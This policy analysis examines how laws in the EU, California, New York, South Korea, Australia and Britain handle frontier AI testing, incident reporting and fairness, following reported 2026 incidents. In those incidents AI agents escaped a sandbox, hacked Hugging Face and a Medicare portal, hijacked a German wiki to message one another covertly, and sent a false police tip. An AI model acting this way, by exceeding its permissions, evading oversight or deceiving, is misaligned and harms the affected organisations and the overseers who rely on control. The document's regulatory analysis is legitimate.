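The message also has to reach somebody who can act on it. OpenAI wrote to an address meant for security tip-offs from the public and described a "security vulnerability". Services Australia staff found the email almost 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after OpenAI's email. A law would therefore need to name an office that receives reports at any hour and passes them on. Some state and EU rules already set deadlines for reporting certain incidents.

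The most valuable report for Hugging Face would have covered the escapes in late May, before the attack. A duty to report near misses would have required it, but a duty to report only harm to outsiders would not. An official who read it could have asked why the evaluation was still running, but the report would have helped only if that official had the power to stop the evaluation or OpenAI had listened.

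### Two lawsuits over Hugging Face

Breaking into a computer was illegal long before AI, but hacking laws mostly assume a person meant to do it. The first lawsuit over the attack tests how far those laws cover a company whose software acts without instructions. Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, filed the suit against OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September.

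LASST alleges that OpenAI violated California's computer-crime law by "knowingly" accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, or causing that access. It also relies on a state law, in force since January, that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes both claims. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group wants the court to prevent a repeat and that OpenAI says the case has no merit.

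The January law removes OpenAI's most obvious excuse, but it doesn't show that anyone at the company acted knowingly. OpenAI maintains that the models' actions were unintended. LASST argues that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running out of control without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The warnings from May support that argument. LASST may have more trouble with another part of the January law, which refers to harm "to the plaintiff", because the agents attacked Hugging Face rather than LASST.

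In the latest major step, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit in the same court on 16 November. He accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance by testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to contain them, and of misleading the public about its testing. He wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each violation. If the judge counted only the 80 or so losses of control, the fines would total about $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. They could be far higher if the judge counted each person the company had misled.

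The injunction could matter more than the money, because a judge could order OpenAI to contain its models during tests. That order would create a version of the missing duty in California, but only for one company and only after an attack. OpenAI objects that the state is singling it out over a problem every major developer faces. Anthropic's disclosures support the claim that other developers share the problem, but that is a better argument for a general rule than for leaving OpenAI alone.

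Privacy law would have helped less. It usually makes the organisation that holds personal data responsible for telling people about a breach. California alleges that OpenAI's agents entered dozens of other organisations' systems and in some cases reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses. Those employers can't warn anyone until they learn of the intrusion, and OpenAI is the company most likely to know about it. The Medicare case may not have involved any personal data.

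### Would harsh duties discourage disclosure?

The companies uncovered much of this themselves. Services Australia apparently did not know that anyone had entered its portal until OpenAI wrote to it. OpenAI also published its technical report on Hugging Face on 26 August, and its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) links to an investigation by the evaluator METR. Fear of a fine or prosecution could make a company search less thoroughly for incidents and share less about those it finds.

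But voluntary disclosure left a lot out. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A month later, California's complaint alleged more than 80 losses of control, though the two counts may use different definitions. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his September subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

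The effect of a penalty on disclosure depends on how the law treats companies that report. Suppose a company pays $10 million if it reports an incident and $50 million if it hides one and gets caught. Hiding is cheaper on average if the chance of getting caught is below 20%. If a prompt report costs only $1 million, that threshold falls to 2%. American aviation has long used a similar idea. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run scheme within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension.

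Leniency for reporting incidents doesn't help if a company never looks for them. A law would also have to require companies to keep records of what their agents do and search those records regularly. OpenAI's review shows that this is possible even for billions of runs, though the company took almost two months to find the Medicare breach.

### Australia changes course, but not yet its law

In April 2026, two months before the Medicare breach, the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) repeated the National AI Plan's position that established laws would remain the foundation for dealing with AI risks.

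Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained in September that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the health system breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The government set up a taskforce and ordered a review from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. By 25 September, mandatory reporting was a possible part of the AI laws planned for 2027 (The Straits Times, 2026, *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system*).

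PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, but called its later cooperation constructive. It also criticised the government's own arrangements. Agencies had well-tested procedures for malicious hackers but none designed for an incident of this kind, and doubts about how new the incident was delayed any wider response.

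On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of PM&C's recommendations and announced its six duties for frontier developers. The country's AI Safety Institute would independently assess models, and a new regulator could penalise companies that refused assessment or were slow to report incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, notes that the security controls would apply during development as well as deployment, so they could cover the stage when the Medicare breach happened.

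PM&C also suggested a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. A company would commit it if a model it developed behaved harmfully and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended a break-in, a requirement that is the main difficulty with ordinary hacking law. Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

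PM&C recommended that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with fixed deadlines, including for misaligned behaviour. Such reporting could cover near misses like those in May. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no new duty and set no start date. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test the models.

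PM&C also wants frontier companies to do more of their research and training in Australia, to give the government more leverage over them. That would make inspections easier, but a government trying to attract these companies may hesitate to fine them.

Under the policy announced in November, Australia will no longer rely on existing law for frontier AI safety and security, as it did under the National AI Plan. It still relies on existing law for unfair decisions and most other harms from AI. The new duties need legislation, which the government plans for 2027. So if another company's agent had broken into the Medicare portal in early December, that company would have had no duty under the new scheme to tell Services Australia.

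## What do the binding laws require, and have they closed the gaps?

The European Union, California and South Korea already have binding laws for frontier developers, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU requires developers to test their most powerful models and can order a company to withdraw one. California and New York mostly require a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. None of these laws requires official approval before a model is released, and no fines under them were publicly known by early December 2026. The laws have done least for fairness, because the EU postponed most of its fairness rules to December 2027.

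### Which models the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from a model's most advanced capabilities. According to the legal text in law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, the EU presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic computer calculations).

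A common rule of thumb estimates this figure as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below Europe's threshold of 10^25. A model with 400 billion weights trained on the same data needs about 3.6 × 10^25, which is above it. California and New York set their threshold at 10^26, so the larger model would exceed the threshold in Europe but not in those states.

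Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less of it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can therefore designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it is an exception and poses no such risk.

The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the Commission may hear of a model before its training ends. The Act also covers open-weight models with systemic risk, which the White House left out of its August framework.

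### Four duties and a voluntary code

Article 55 of the Act, in the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, gives these developers four duties:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including tests in which people try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- record serious incidents and report them "without undue delay";
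- protect the model and the physical infrastructure behind it with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 55 legally requires the developer, which can change the model, to test it. But the developer runs the tests itself, and the article does not set a pass mark or specify how much security is adequate.

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to examine every covered model for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They also agree to send a report on each model, by the time they release it, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. In most cases they must also bring in independent evaluators.

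On security, each signatory has to name the attackers it intends to stop, including at least its own insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. That is close to RAND's third level of protection, and a state agency could still get through.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first companies to sign the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed.

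Meta must still comply with Article 55 despite refusing to sign. It has to show the Commission that it meets the same duties in another adequate way, which may mean more questions and less certainty about the answers. Signing does not guarantee compliance, because only a formal European standard would create a legal presumption that a company has met its duties.

The Code still lets each developer decide how much risk to accept, a weakness it shares with the voluntary safety frameworks. But under the Code, the AI Office can read the developer's reasoning and challenge it.

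### Fines and the power to withdraw a model

The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million.

A fine of that size could change the decision in the earlier example, where a security programme cost $200 million a year but was worth only $50 million to the developer. At one dollar to the euro, the developer would buy the programme if it thought that going without carried more than a one-in-four chance each year of paying the full fine (the $150 million shortfall divided by the €600 million fine). California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would hardly affect the decision.

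The Commission can also demand documents and test a model itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. The Act uses the word "request", but a developer that refuses can be fined. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, publicly mentioned recalls on 11 September when asked about OpenAI's agents, but reserved them for "extreme cases".

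The EU is the clearest example of a government with legal power to stop a frontier model on safety grounds. This power is much narrower than a licensing requirement, because a developer may release a model first and the Commission must then find a reason to intervene. It is weakest against open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, because an order would not delete the copies people already have.

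### What the AI Office has done since August

The duties on developers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a few weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports more than 30 recipients. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

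OpenAI and Anthropic received further requests in October about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, citing Euronews). The AI Office is clearly in a stronger position than AISI, because a developer that gives AISI too little can refuse to provide more.

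According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, by late November the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing people familiar with the matter, that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies (both accounts are in Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The AI Office has not announced a fine, a recall or the result of a model test of its own.

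Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and the office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. Staffing may slow it down more. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A study by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models (cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

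Uuk reports that Pour Demain and other groups also wrote to EU leaders in November. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. A regulator that can't repeat a developer's test has to take much of the developer's report on trust, even if it can fine the developer for a false answer.

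### Do the rules apply inside the laboratory?

The outcome of the expected investigations may depend on whether the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) covers a model that its developer has not released. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception.

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy concludes that the Hugging Face attack probably falls outside the reporting duty, because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. He calls the gap structural, since developers run their most demanding tests before release. In aviation, by contrast, he notes that independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as commercial ones.

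Three arguments support a wider reading. Article 55 requires developers to deal with risks that stem from a model's "development", which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) does not extend the exception for purely internal processes to models with systemic risk, which suggests that a developer can't always avoid the Act by keeping a model for itself. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

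The facts may help the Commission more than any of these arguments. One of the two models OpenAI was testing, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already been released to customers. An exemption for research before release is hard to apply to that model if OpenAI was already offering it in Europe. The Commission's case over the other, a research model, looks much weaker. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had been on sale for months when it sent the false police tip, but it is a small model and may fall below the computing threshold.

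OpenAI has acted cautiously. It notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the Act, according to a headline linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It later reported another case, discovered by outside researchers, in which its agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to message one another.

The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points to a second gap, this one in the deadlines for reporting incidents. The Code requires serious cybersecurity breaches to be reported within five days, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15. The wiki messages caused no measurable harm, so it is unclear whether any deadline applied. The Commission would not say when OpenAI had sent its report. It is also unclear whether any deadline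 applied to the escapes from OpenAI's sandbox in May.

### Europe's fairness rules have to wait

The AI Act deals with unfair decisions mainly through its rules for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, judging creditworthiness and deciding who gets public benefits. These were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU then passed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the dates now in force:

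| High-risk AI | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, including hiring, credit, education and migration | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission's reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies would need were not ready. Suppliers can hardly prove that they meet unfinished standards, but applicants lose 16 months of protection because of the delay.

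Once the rules apply, the supplier of a hiring tool will have to check its training data for bias, keep technical records, design the tool so that people can oversee it, and confirm before sale that it complies. For most of the listed uses, the supplier confirms this itself, without an outside inspector. The Act does not set a fairness measure or a minimum ratio like the American four-fifths rule.

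Some deployers will also have to assess a system's effect on people's fundamental rights before they use it, and send the results to a national authority. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, lenders that score customers, and certain insurers, but not ordinary private employers. Uuk reports that the Commission published a draft form for these assessments in November and is taking comments until 15 January 2027.

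Even after the delay ends, the high-risk rules will cover a system put on the market before December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities must bring older systems into compliance by August 2030, but a private employer could keep using an old hiring tool indefinitely.

The Omnibus also made one useful change for fairness. It gives companies more freedom to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes. Companies need this data to compare outcomes between groups.

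In the meantime, Article 55 covers fairness only marginally. The Act's introduction mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the possible systemic risks, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes threats to fundamental rights. But discrimination is not one of the four risks that signatories of the Code must always examine. European discrimination and data-protection laws still apply to employers and lenders, but applicants face many of the same problems proving their claims as they do in Britain.

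### California: publish a policy and follow it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company tests for catastrophic risk, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. It must send a summary of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

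SB 53 does not specify which tests a company must run or what result should prevent a release. A developer could write a modest framework, follow it exactly and comply. The developer can also weaken the framework later if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. So SB 53 would not have prevented Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause.

Still, the law gives some legal force to promises that were previously unenforceable. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework or a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The law also bars retaliation against employees who report serious dangers.

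In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards the framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied any violation. It said that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also act on their own for long periods. When a company writes the rule it has to follow, vague wording helps the company, and a regulator has to prove what the company promised before it can punish a breach.

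The definition of a catastrophic risk is also narrow. It covers only risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so it excludes biased hiring software.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" and 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face attack caused neither. A model deceiving its developer can count even if nobody is injured, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents got around the company's controls during a test of hacking skill, so lawyers could argue for or against counting the incident under the deception rule.

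California keeps these reports confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services won't publish its first anonymized summary before January 2027. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many reports developers have filed. No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. In its November lawsuit against OpenAI, the state seeks $2,500 per violation, the same amount as the limit in California's much older law on unfair business practices.

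### New York and South Korea

New York's RAISE Act started out much stronger. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it to resemble California's. The rewrite removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

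The law that remains requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The law has not been enforced yet, because it does not apply until January.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers whose models pass 10^26 operations and meet further conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. Companies that offer AI for "high-impact" uses, such as hiring and lending, must manage risks, arrange human oversight and be able to explain results.

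South Korea's science ministry can investigate companies and order them to stop or correct violations. But the highest fine is 30 million won, about US$20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A fine that small would have little effect on a frontier developer, though it would matter to a start-up.

| Law | Must the developer test? | Deadline for serious incidents | Highest fine | Can the government stop a release? |
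|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Yes, but without a general approval before release |
| California SB 53 | Only as its own framework provides | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Only as its own framework provides | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
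| South Korea AI Basic Act | It must assess risks | No fixed number of days in the Act | 30 million won | Only by ordering a company to stop a violation |

### Washington tries to override the states

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order against state AI laws that he considered too burdensome. He used it to create a Justice Department task force to sue states, direct the Commerce Department to list objectionable laws, and threaten to withhold some broadband funding. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety. The White House sent Congress its recommendations in March 2026.

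A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. A court would have to strike it down or Congress would have to override it, and neither has happened to California's law, so it remains in force. The main court challenge has been to Colorado's discrimination law, which the state replaced before any court ruled.

SB 53 is probably harder to challenge in court than Colorado's law was. The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law would push companies to adjust decisions by race, and nothing in SB 53 does that. A developer could still argue that compulsory publication violates its freedom of speech, or that one state is regulating a national market.

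Congress is now less likely to override state laws on the president's terms. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report. The new Congress might still override state laws in exchange for federal duties on developers. An override without such duties would remove the United States' only general laws on frontier safety.

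The uncertainty complicates compliance and enforcement even while the laws remain in force. A developer deciding how much to spend on compliance in New York has to guess whether the law will last, and a state official has to consider whether imposing a first penalty will prompt a federal lawsuit.

### Have the laws changed what developers do?

Published frameworks are weak evidence that the binding laws have closed the gaps, because twelve companies had already published one when METR counted them in 2025, before SB 53 took effect. SB 53 now requires large developers to keep publishing even when it becomes inconvenient, and they can be fined for ignoring their frameworks.

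Incident reports are better evidence. OpenAI filed its report on the German wiki with a regulator that could question the company, and Regnier told reporters that such a report must be precise about what the company will do next. But outside researchers found the wiki before any official did.

The laws did not prevent the incidents of June and July. SB 53 had been in force for about six months, and the EU's duties had applied for almost a year but were not yet enforceable. If the Commission opens its investigations and decides how far the research exemption extends, it will become clearer whether European enforcement improves containment.

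Some companies have kept their best products out of Europe, as opponents of the AI Act often warn they will, but usually because of other laws. In 2024 Apple delayed its AI features in the EU and blamed competition rules, while Meta withheld a model that could interpret images and cited an unpredictable regulatory environment, after a dispute over using Europeans' data for training. No frontier launch is publicly known to have been delayed or cancelled because of Article 55. But Cornelißen reports that the Commission has declined to say which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are available in the EU, so an unannounced delay could be hard to spot.

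The table applies the four tests to each law as it stood in early December 2026.

| Law | Subject | Coverage | Reach | Timing | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Safety testing | Good for models above the threshold | Developer | Before release under the Code; disputed for unreleased models | Strong on paper; no fine yet |
| EU AI Act | Fairness | Slight now; broad for high-risk uses from December 2027 | Suppliers and some deployers | Before sale or use, once the rules apply | Little until December 2027 |
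| EU AI Act | Security | Good, though "adequate" is vague | Developer | Before a theft; disputed for unreleased models | Strong on paper; no fine yet |
| California SB 53 | Safety testing | Catastrophic risks only, by the developer's own methods | Large developers | Before or at release, and during internal use | Modest fines; none known |
| California SB 53 | Fairness | None | Nobody | None | None |
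| California SB 53 | Security | Unreleased weights, to the developer's own standard | Large developers | Before a theft | Modest fines; none known |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety testing and security | Similar to California | Large developers | From January 2027 | Modest fines, not yet available |
| New York RAISE Act | Fairness | None | Nobody | None | None |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Safety testing | Risk assessment for the largest models | Developer | Throughout the model's life | Very small fines, suspended at first |
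| South Korea AI Basic Act | Fairness | Partial: oversight and explanation in high-impact uses | Companies offering the AI | Mostly before and during use | Very small fines, suspended at first |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Security | No specific standard for model weights | Nobody specifically | None | None |

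## Why do governments decline to require testing?

The European Union already requires developers to test their most powerful models, so other governments can't claim that such a law is impossible to write. Ministers who decline to pass one give some mix of six reasons. They fear that it could deprive their country of the best models, slow innovation, rest on immature science, go out of date, make companies less frank, or achieve little unless other countries act too. Britain is a useful example because its prime minister has warned that AI could escape human control, yet his business secretary rejected compulsory testing in December 2026.

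The reasons for not requiring testing count more against some laws than others. A testing duty requires a developer to submit its model for independent tests before release, but the developer still decides whether to release it. A licence forbids release until an official approves. A fixed technical test writes a particular test and pass mark into the law. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, examined a US proposal for a very mild testing duty. Under the proposal, CAISI would evaluate frontier models before release but couldn't block them, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

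### Britain's debate

Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the new Trump administration. Keir Starmer's government never introduced it.

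Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in the summer of 2026, and his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, at first left the question open. On 4 September the MP Chi Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face attack (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to another committee chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

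Around the same time, he told an audience at Labour's conference that he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, partly because its copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers of the law firm CMS called this an overstatement. Copyright owners can sue a developer that copies their work without permission, but the copying is unlikely to be a crime. A ban on training in Britain also wouldn't address the practical problem, since the frontier models people use there come from abroad.

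In his speech of 12 October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but put more weight on expertise. He recalled that early laws to protect children in mills achieved little until Britain created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors. This is a good argument for funding AISI's hundred or so technical experts, but not for doing without legislation. The inspectors could enter mills because the Factory Act of 1833 gave them that power, and AISI has no equivalent.

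In a letter of 29 November, AISI's directors warned Burnham that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it if nothing changed, though they were highly uncertain. Burnham read this to MPs the next day, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

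Burnham proposed four principles for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he wants to reach during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. One is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risk, possibly from inside the companies. At home, he asked companies to be transparent and offered AISI's help with independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The statement does not mention a legal duty to accept that help.

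On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, told the Doha Forum that "released models cannot be recalled" (Constantin (2026), *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*). She asked American and Chinese developers to let independent experts test their models before release (Lin (2026), *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*). The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that such testing should not become a legal duty. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett (2026), *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

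### Would a testing law cost Britain access?

Reynolds worried most that a legal step might lose Britain "access to the frontier models". He said that having rules and no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. Officials also fear that a new regulator could lose AISI its early access to American models, according to a Guardian report cited in Constantin (2026), *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*.

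Narayan made the fullest version of this case in July, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). To his knowledge, no country outside the United States had used a statute to obtain models before release. Britain was the only one of those countries able to test closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and it had gained that access by building an institute the companies wanted to work with. He didn't rule out a statute, but asked why Britain should replace a working method with an unproven one.

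This argument is serious because none of the three companies has to sell in Britain, and companies do sometimes withhold products over regulation. OpenAI switched ChatGPT off in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after the data-protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and other companies have delayed products across the EU. But those disputes were mostly about privacy and competition, which Britain already has laws on, and none is known to have been about a requirement to test.

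The US government caused Britain's worst losses of access to AI models in 2026. In June it cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and during the year it also asked developers not to share new models with AISI before release. Britain had no testing law on either occasion, so not requiring tests did not protect its access. Narayan himself called that access "very tenuous".

That access has also been incomplete. In 2024 MPs found that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. At the July hearing the MP Charlie Maynard said that AISI had been unable to verify how well the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5 it had only interim results from a compressed testing period. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail.

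His point about statutes is also weaker than it seems, because few governments had tried to get access by law and the EU could not enforce its testing rules until the following month.

The risk of losing access to a developer's models probably depends on how burdensome the testing requirement is. A developer that makes £300 million a year in Britain is unlikely to leave over a test that costs it £10 million, but it might if officials could hold up a launch indefinitely. It might also resist a cheap test if it expected twenty other countries to follow with slightly different rules.

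### Innovation and the advantage of large firms

Britain's 2023 white paper and Australia's Productivity Commission both opposed early or general AI rules, arguing that they would discourage innovation. The best evidence for this concern comes from Europe's data-protection law, the GDPR. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) that the law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the arrival of new ones. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% after the law took effect. The market for those suppliers also became more concentrated, so a law meant to restrain large technology companies may have helped some of them.

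A duty to test frontier models would apply to very few companies, whereas nearly every business that handles personal data has to follow the GDPR. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs. Lawmakers can exempt start-ups with a threshold, as California does for most of its duties.

The best-known cost estimates are for the EU's AI Act and do not cover the testing of a frontier model. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying with the proposed Act would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a high-risk AI system priced at about €170,000, and that checking would add another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of between 5% and 9% of the price. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually opposes technology regulation, put the total cost to Europe's economy at €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's figures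 replied that the think tank had relied on a worst case, in which companies had none of the required procedures in place.

A rough calculation suggests that a frontier developer has much more reason to fear regulatory delay than the cost of testing. A $5 million evaluation would add 2.5% to the cost of a $200 million training run, which is about the estimated cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra. If the finished model would earn $2 billion a year, each month's delay would cost about $170 million. Competitors would gain some of that money unless they faced the same delay.

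Holding back from regulation doesn't reliably protect small companies either. In a debate recorded by Westminster Brief, an MP who used to work for Ofcom recalled that, to support innovation, Britain had held back from regulating the internet, and that large companies had mostly taken it over anyway. Nobody can know what would have happened with regulation. According to SCL, a House of Lords committee warned in 2024 of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which big companies shape the rules to suit themselves. They can do this under a voluntary scheme too, since the White House showed a few leading developers a draft of its testing framework.

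Narayan himself told a UK Parliament committee that people too often see innovation and safety as competing, and that Britain will benefit from AI only if people trust it enough to use it.

### What evaluations cannot establish

Elizabeth Kelly, who led CAISI's predecessor, told a Reuters conference in December 2024 that policymakers struggled to recommend safeguards because nobody knew which ones worked. In a letter of 29 November 2026, AISI wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

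One difficulty is that a test can underestimate a model's abilities. A model that fails to break into a network may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues examined techniques that improve a finished model at low cost, such as letting it use other software. Most improved results more than using five times the training computation would have. A model might therefore pass a test and become dangerous months later, when somebody finds a better way to use it. Before the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, the UK government acknowledged that frontier capabilities "may be greater than we have been able to assess".

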